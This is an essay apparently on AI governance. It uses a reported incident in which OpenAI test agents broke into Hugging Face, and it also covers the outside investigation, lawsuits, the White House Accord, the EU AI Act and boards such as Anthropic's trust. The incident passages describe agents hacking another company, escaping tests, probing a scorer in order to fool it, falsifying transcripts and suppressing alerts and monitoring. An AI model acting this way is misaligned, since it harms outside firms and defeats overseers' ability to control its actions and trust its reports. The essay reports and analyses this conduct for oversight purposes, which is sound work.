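Hugging Face found the attack, stopped it and published an account of it before OpenAI knew it was involved. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* relays a Reuters report in which two people said that OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but declined to specify them. OpenAI's own dates also put the discovery four days after the announcement.

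On 27 June OpenAI's responders correctly worked out that agents were using the shared service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network, but judged that the test could go on. Lack of technical skill therefore doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings.

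A simple rule, such as stopping any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, might have interrupted these events in May. Someone who has never trained a frontier model could write that rule, but they would need to know that agents sometimes behave this way. In May, the people who had seen this behavior at OpenAI worked for the company.

Scale makes it harder for a company to know what its own systems are doing. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff struggle to monitor them all in real time. Monitoring has apparently improved since, though OpenAI seems to have been much slower to stop a problem than to notice it. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company noticed within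 minutes when another agent escaped on 20 September, but the training run continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested this account.

Faster alerts also help only if they keep working. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the lawsuit refers to an OpenAI disclosure from early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A company could therefore know less about its own operations as its models improve.

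Hugging Face's response also exposed a gap in emergency planning. Its staff needed AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because records of an attack look much like instructions for one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

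It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Developers could instead approve emergency responders in advance, so that their safeguards don't block the people repairing the damage. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that kind of access, but only after the attack. A hospital or water company with fewer specialists might not have found a substitute so quickly.

### From an invitation to a published report

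OpenAI then let outsiders examine what its agents had done. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which has received grants from Coefficient Giving. Their investigation shows how much a company can control even when it cooperates.

1. **Scope.** On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, the two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and added a question about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed.
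2. **Access.** The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, records of agents' actions and reasoning that OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the gaps this left, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and could account for most of what the agents had done on the message board.
3. **Analysis.** Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, with roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They took no fee.
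4. **Redaction.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report had contained more than a hundred.
5. **Publication.** The report came out on 26 August. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

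The investigators found that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This revised OpenAI's explanation from July, which said its models broke in to get solutions to the test.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of its targets. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Agents broke into another company partly to get round such a check, but OpenAI hadn't switched one on.

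That difference affects how to prevent another attack. Removing impossible tasks might have taken away the agents' reason to investigate the scorer, but hiding the answers better would not have. People outside a frontier developer can therefore improve on the company's understanding of its own models if it shares enough information with them.

The investigators describe several weaknesses in their evidence. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. Their main research assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes, sometimes took the side of the agent it was reviewing, and might have misled them without their noticing. Agents had falsified parts of the record in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every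 case the investigators found was a small trial.

The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether its planned repairs would work. A government deciding whether to let tests resume would want to know those things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a fuller inquiry, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy dealt with the cause. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

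Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report easier to trust, but the same pressure will recur whenever investigators depend on a company's goodwill for access.

A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the LessWrong forum objected to OpenAI's terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents if companies would not grant it. OpenAI did share more than it had first planned, and the investigators praised its staff for being forthcoming. But OpenAI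 did so voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could share less.

### What governments did

Governments had little part in discovering or tracing the attack. According to Reuters' source, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened a formal investigation. OpenAI's technical report credits METR, Redwood, the security company CrowdStrike and the affected businesses with helping in the response, but it does not list any government agency among them.

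OpenAI was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model when it traced the attack to its agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Officials were weighing that release while the company was still working out what another of its models had done.

The national cyber agency, CISA, was also poorly placed to help. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had reported in May that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future made it harder for companies to know whom to tell about threats. Two other sources said the agency had taken a secondary role in the government's response to AI models that can hack. These accounts are anonymous, and many of the remaining staff were experienced. Still, the accounts suggest that a government can lose its knowledge of emergencies through its own decisions,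 even though neither companies nor donors can easily replace that knowledge.

Most official activity came after OpenAI's announcement and began with requests for information. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) took its facts from OpenAI's statements and press reports. It also raised the problem of safeguards that block defenders. In September, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry.

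A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released an experimental artificial intelligence model". The research model was in fact for internal use only. The mistake is small, but an official who made it might try to prevent the next attack with stricter rules on releases, which would not apply to internal models.

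Governments got more information once they could compel companies to disclose it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued it on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

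OpenAI replied that it has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But if the two figures are accurate, a state legal office learned of more than 50 cases that the public hadn't heard about. METR and Redwood had far more expertise in AI than that office, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A government that wants to know what is happening inside a company may need lawyers as much as machine-learning researchers.

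### Keeping specialists in government

A government can subpoena a company's documents, but it needs staff who can understand them. Berger claims that government AI safety institutes struggle to keep staff. If so, the documents will be harder to interpret, because people who leave take their testing skills and their knowledge of particular companies with them.

The claim is plausible, but Berger gave no figures for pay, vacancies or departures. He also has some interest in making it, since a weak institute strengthens the case for philanthropy. A proper test would compare how long technical staff stay at an institute, at AI companies and at nonprofits such as METR, because high turnover might be normal across the field.

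Pay is the most likely cause. Some safety specialists could earn more than $1 million at AI companies, and hiring ten researchers at $1 million each would use up the American institute's whole budget for 2024. The British institute has more to spend, but it also has to pay for computing and other staff. Donors face the same competition, as Coefficient found when it tried to hire grantmakers. Berger's remark is therefore better evidence of a shortage of specialists than of a failing specific to governments.

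He proposes that donors train people whom regulators can hire later. This helps with recruitment but does little to make anyone stay. To keep its testers, a government could pay them more, or give them access and powers that they wouldn't have elsewhere. CISA's troubles suggest that it would also need to avoid cutting their posts.

### What donors saw early, and who advises them

Donors' best claim to expertise is that they took the danger of AI seriously long before most officials did. Berger said that events his colleagues predicted many years ago are now happening. He was a little sceptical of the attention to AI when he joined the organisation, which makes his account slightly more credible than that of someone who had always believed in it.

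The early interest came from a small group. Smith reports that Coefficient's founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. He thinks this put Coefficient years ahead on AI safety but also drew criticism from people in the industry who think the fears are overstated. Even if those critics are wrong about the danger, they may be right that a close group can share blind spots.

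People who predicted that AI would become dangerous also don't necessarily know how to respond. Someone could foresee that agents would escape from a test without knowing how a hospital keeps treating patients when its computers fail. Coefficient has some practical knowledge of emergencies from its work on pandemics, and Berger said that many of its staff, such as a vaccine developer, come from outside effective altruism.

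Coefficient's circle still overlaps with that of the other large donor, the OpenAI Foundation, which hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on preventing and treating disease. The two organisations also share information. Sharing experienced people is sensible when there are so few, but the foundation's arrival therefore adds less independent judgement than its wealth might suggest. Recruiting a vaccine specialist broadens Coefficient's knowledge of vaccines, but to find out whether it is wrong about AI, it would need to listen to informed people who disagree with it about AI and let them influence some of its grants.

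## Authority: who can make others comply

METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but California's attorney general could demand information with a subpoena.

A company has authority over its own business. Its managers can delay a release, cut off a customer who misuses a model or dismiss staff who ignore its rules, all within hours. They can't give orders to a competitor, so Google was free to continue when OpenAI halted training for 11 days. Managers can repeal any rule they made for themselves, as Anthropic's did with the pledge to pause.

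Donors get their authority from contracts. A grant agreement can specify what the money is for, and the donor can stop paying if the grantee does something else. But a grantee can turn the money down, and a company that never applied for a grant isn't bound by its terms. The OpenAI Foundation is an exception, because it controls OpenAI and can replace the company's directors.

A government can bind everyone in its territory, whether or not they agree, and can back its orders with fines or prison. It can also influence companies abroad by setting conditions for selling in its market or buying its exports. But officials need a law that gives them the power, and the US Congress hasn't passed one that sets safety rules for frontier AI.

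### The White House Accord

The US government has mostly relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, each company promised four layers of control over its frontier models:

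1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

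On 3 December the companies met Trump's AI task force and agreed on dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

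Neither the Accord nor the reported terms of December mention a penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding. If a company had no auditor on 1 January, the White House could criticise it publicly, and the press probably would. A president can also punish a company in other ways, such as withholding government contracts, but that would depend on his opinion of the company, not on a rule.

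Existing law may offer one way to make companies comply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor. It would be less likely to do so if the company admitted to having none.

The terms let the companies decide much about how they are audited. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company hires its own auditor, and the signatories will work out shared standards among themselves. Two companies could both pass their audits even if one tested its models far less than the other. The Accord also doesn't apply to developers that didn't sign it, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

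Still, the deadlines are better than a general promise to be careful, because a reporter can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor and expect a yes or a no.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how far the companies could show they had kept these commitments.

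They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest.

The 16 companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

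Companies did worst on protecting their weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure.)

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the company might guard its weights well and have good reason not to publish how. The 92 per cent average for marking AI-generated audio and images is also less impressive than it looks, as half the companies made no such models and could pass without doing anything. The study also can't show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, since a company might have tested its models anyway. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

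The promises also depended on who was president. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published one, even though publishing a document is about the easiest promise to keep and to check.

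The other twelve companies published frameworks, but several have since rewritten them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared each commitment across successive versions of seven of those companies' frameworks. About 75 per cent of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the many new commitments the companies added also count as changes, the share falls to just under half.

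Zhu then looked at how the companies explained their revisions. For 64 per cent of the significant changes, readers could not have told from the company's explanation what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30 per cent when explanations got credit for mentioning the general subject. Companies were less open about weaker commitments than about stronger ones. For example, Google DeepMind used to illustrate one danger threshold with AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version drops the number and refers only to historical rates, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

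These percentages depend on judgement. AI models made by Anthropic, one of the seven companies, did the first round of coding and most of the checks on it. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The direction of the result stayed the same when different models repeated part of the work, but the threshold for counting an explanation as clear rather than vague changed.

The latest general assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In July, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers on six subjects, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got an A on any subject, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures,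 Report Warns*.

The grades measure how adequate the experts found a company's practices, not how many promises it had kept. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, which signed the Accord two months later, hadn't answered the survey.

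The leading developers did much of what they promised, and a government that wanted quick results was probably right to ask for promises. But the companies were free to choose which ones to keep, and several weakened the one that would have burdened them most.

### What governments can compel

The European Union probably has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion.

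Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. According to Zhu, signatories must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

Before the enforcement powers began, the Commission had tried to get access to models good at hacking. It got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026. But Anthropic told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share its model Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, which cites CNBC. People familiar with the talks said the US government generally opposed giving the model to foreign governments.

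Even with the new powers, a developer could still face a European order to hand something over and an American order not to, and only the American government can prosecute the developer's executives at home. The EU's most severe sanction, withdrawing a model from the European market, wouldn't stop an American company from running the model in its own laboratories, so it may not prevent dangers that come from what happens inside the company, as the danger from OpenAI's agents did.

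California and New York have passed laws that mainly require AI companies to disclose what they are doing and let them set their own safety standards. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, publish and justify any significant change to it within 30 days, and report serious incidents. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

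California's penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Disclosure duties can also be easy to satisfy on paper. Zhu found no sign that companies explained their revisions better after the California law took effect, but had only eight revisions to compare and could have missed a modest improvement.

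The state's lawsuit against OpenAI may matter more. It relies partly on public nuisance, a much older area of law. The state is asking a court to order changes in how OpenAI runs part of its business, which neither the Accord nor an auditor can do.

Congress could take some of these powers away. In March, the White House proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The proposal had not become law by July, when the database last collected it.

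The federal government can compel companies to act without new legislation. NDTV reported that the government cited national security in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and lifted the ban on 30 June. It can also bring criminal and civil cases under existing law. The National Law Review reports that the Department of Justice set up a task force to coordinate such cases, but its founding memo emphasises protecting American AI from foreign misuse and avoiding "burdensome regulation". Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening an investigation or bringing charges, which could slow them down.

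#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026).

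The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), expects a report on AI's risks and opportunities by then. The Force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

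Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system for laboratories to report hacks and other incidents to the government. The Force told companies that it would not tolerate late reports. But participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and the Force's ability to enforce this demand depends on the powers its leaders hold in their other jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, while Kupor's office mainly deals with federal employees.

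The Force could become useful anyway, because companies would have a single place to report incidents. That would help less with incidents that a company hadn't noticed or preferred to hide.

#### What Congress can do

Only Congress can give a federal agency lasting powers like the Commission's. The November 2026 elections don't make passing such a law much easier. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, could veto it until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

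The new Congress, which meets in January, can investigate sooner than it can legislate, because its committees can subpoena documents and witnesses without the president's consent. Its members could also use the Accord as a first draft of a law. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Companies that have agreed to hire auditors would find it awkward to oppose a law that requires audits.

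### How long a law takes

Amodei and Berger argue that governments move too slowly for AI. The EU's AI Act is a good test of that claim because it has gone from proposal to enforcement. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the EU's legislators adopted it on 13 June 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

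That is more than five years, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The Commission still had no power to enforce the rules for such models when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Some of the delay was useful. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations, after seeing how the technology was developing. A law passed sooner might have missed the companies that matter most. Part of the delay was also deliberate, to give companies time to comply.

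| Measure | Start | Took effect | Time | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement, August 2026 | Over 5 years | Fines, or withdrawal from the market |
| California's frontier AI law | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | About 1 year | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Signing, September 2026 | First deadlines, December 2026 | 3 months | None stated |
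| US export controls on Claude Fable 5 | Model's release, June 2026 | June 2026 | 3 days | Legal penalties |

California was much faster than the EU, although its effort took nearly two years counting a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The quickest measure in the table was a government order, which is evidence against the idea that governments can't keep up.

Governments that act this quickly can also reverse their policies quickly. In January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* recounts. Seventeen months later he ordered a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. A developer planning several years of safety work could not have relied on either policy.

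So the criticism that governments are slow applies to legislation but not to governments in general. The slowness of legislation is also a reason to pass laws early and let an agency update the details, such as the amount of computation that triggers a duty, without new legislation.

### Powers for a crisis

In an emergency, officials can use only the powers, staff and contacts they already have. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for working out which of these a government should prepare.

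Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm and prepare for those at the top. Influenza led Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not account for spread by people without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. Experts disagree widely about how AI will develop, so ranking AI dangers by likelihood would be even less reliable. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without guessing which will happen.

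1. **Choose varied scenarios.** They cover four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological dangers and cyber dangers. For each threat they pick three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations of answers. This keeps one kind of crisis from dominating. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that US emergency planners once used involved terrorism.
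2. **List capabilities.** Each one pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off computing power. They list 65.
3. **Apply three gates.** For every capability in every scenario, a rater answers yes or no. Does the scenario call for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it?
4. **Score the capability.** The rater gives it 1 to 3 for effectiveness and 1 to 3 for the harm it would do to others.
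5. **Apply a decision rule.** The government decides what it cares about most, and counts the share of scenarios in which each capability qualifies.

The "no-regret" rule accepts a capability in a scenario that calls for it if its effectiveness is rated at least 2 and its harm to others at most 2. A stricter rule, "decisive-only", requires an effectiveness of 3. The table uses invented ratings to apply both rules to one capability, the ability to order cloud companies to shut down certain computers.

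| Scenario | Needed? | Effectiveness | Harm to others | No-regret | Decisive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to rented computers | Yes | 3 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| A faction uses a company's AI to seize power | Yes | 2 | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| AI agents attack from servers that hospitals also use | Yes | 3 | 3 | Fail | Fail |
| Someone designs a pathogen on a home computer | No | – | – | Fail | Fail |

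The capability passes in half of the scenarios under the first rule and in a quarter under the second. A government can switch rules without redoing the ratings, which helps when ministers disagree about how much risk to accept.

In the paper's trial of the method, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules, because coordination helps in nearly every crisis. But coordination rarely ends a crisis, so under the decisive-only rule mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for cutting off deployed models.

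The trial also suggested that governments are least ready for loss of control and concentration of power. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological dangers and 36 per cent for cyber dangers. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had prepared 11 might still fail.

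These numbers are provisional. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of using a panel of outside experts. It also assumed a generally competent government, so the results don't show how ready Britain or the United States is. The pattern is plausible, because governments already have health and cyber agencies but have never had to stop an AI that was copying itself. But the raters also knew this, and their scores may simply reflect it.

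Mengesha and colleagues first recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking in advance that officials know whom to call at AI laboratories, suppliers and allied regulators. These steps are modest enough to take even if the numbers turn out to be wrong. In the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19, governments built such networks only after each crisis had begun.

Cutting off computing power is harder to arrange because it depends on where the computers are. A cloud company can shut down its own machines anywhere, and the government of the country where they are located can order it to. A British minister could do neither if a model in an American data centre got out of control, and would need an agreement with the US government made before the crisis began.

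## Accountability: who can correct or remove the leader

A leader with the power to make others comply can also make them comply with a bad decision. If it approves a dangerous model or spends years on the wrong defences, someone else needs to be able to put that right. Whether they can depends on four things:

1. Who must answer for the decision?
2. To whom must they answer?
3. What information does the questioner have, apart from the leader's own account?
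4. What can the questioner do about it?

An arrangement can fail at any of these steps. METR and Redwood got information about the Hugging Face attack but couldn't make OpenAI change anything. California's attorney general can ask a court to order OpenAI to make changes.

| Leader | Answers to | Main sources of information | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a company | Its board | Reports from management | Dismissal |
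| Company | Courts and regulators | Subpoenas, required disclosures, lawsuits | Damages, fines, orders to change |
| Elected government | Voters, legislature, courts | Hearings, public records, the press | Electoral defeat, loss of funding, a ruling against it |
| Donor | The foundation's own board, tax and charity officials | Tax filings, published grants | Penalties for breaking the law, but none for poor judgement |

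### Boards and shareholders

A chief executive answers to a board of directors, and in most companies the shareholders elect the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this may not protect the public, because only shareholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Customers and suppliers can negotiate their contracts with the company, but other people affected by its AI have no contract with it. If a profitable decision endangers outsiders, nobody in this chain has the job of correcting it.

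Courts provide some of the missing accountability, because people can sue a company that has harmed them and demand its internal documents. They usually can't sue until the harm has happened, though, and a case can take years. Legislators can question executives in public and use the answers to write a law, but they can't dismiss the executives.

Companies also consult the public voluntarily. Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. Obsolete dismisses this as little more than market research, since the company decides whether and how to use the answers. That seems harsh, since the exercise may well have improved the constitution, but the criticism is right about accountability because the participants could do nothing if Anthropic ignored them.

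Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Anthropic concedes that this structure lets directors protect the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Both companies have therefore given another body authority over the board.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trustees would elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and eventually three. According to Anthropic's announcement, directors chosen by the trustees became a majority of a larger board in April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company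 Novartis.

The Trust's influence reaches the company's models in four steps.

1. The existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with Anthropic. In the original design each serves a one-year term.
2. The trustees elect, and can remove, four of the seven directors.
3. The board supervises the chief executive and can dismiss him.
4. The chief executive and his staff decide what to train and release.

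The trustees have no direct power to dismiss Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If they thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to act before the release. Anthropic created the Trust with extreme events in mind, but there may not be time for these steps during such an event.

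The Trust can also lose its board majority by accident. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October. That left the Trust's directors with three of the six filled seats, and the company's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

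Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave its seven co-founders a jointly held share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it. While all seven remain, any four can therefore outvote all the public investors combined. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, Popular AI reports.

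The founders hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the outstanding shares at $1.1 trillion, at $83 each, which puts the founders' stake at roughly 13 per cent of the company. They could sell much of that stake and still control these votes, because the special share carries no financial stake of its own.

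The Trust and the founders can check each other, since neither appoints the whole board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees, who have their own class of voting shares, side with them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The directors' backgrounds partly support him. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan has useful experience of testing dangerous products from running a drug company, but neither man is an AI researcher, so they will depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

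Outsiders can't fully judge how secure the Trust is, because the agreement that governs it isn't public. Anthropic has said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It added this as a failsafe because the Trust was an experiment. This is a reasonable precaution in case the Trust is badly designed, but shareholders could also use it to remove a well-designed Trust that had become inconvenient.

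Even a board free from shareholder control is constrained by money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so its board could probably afford a pause of some months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to fund.

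On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" over safety, Hindustan Times reported. Many people would welcome that if a president were demanding a reckless release. But voters and legislators also use political pressure to correct companies, and Amodei's promise leaves Anthropic to judge whether it is facing a reckless demand or a legitimate correction.

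### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a business to raise money. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of that business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts how the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to change that plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business under the October 2025 restructuring.

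The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lists its powers:

- The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them.
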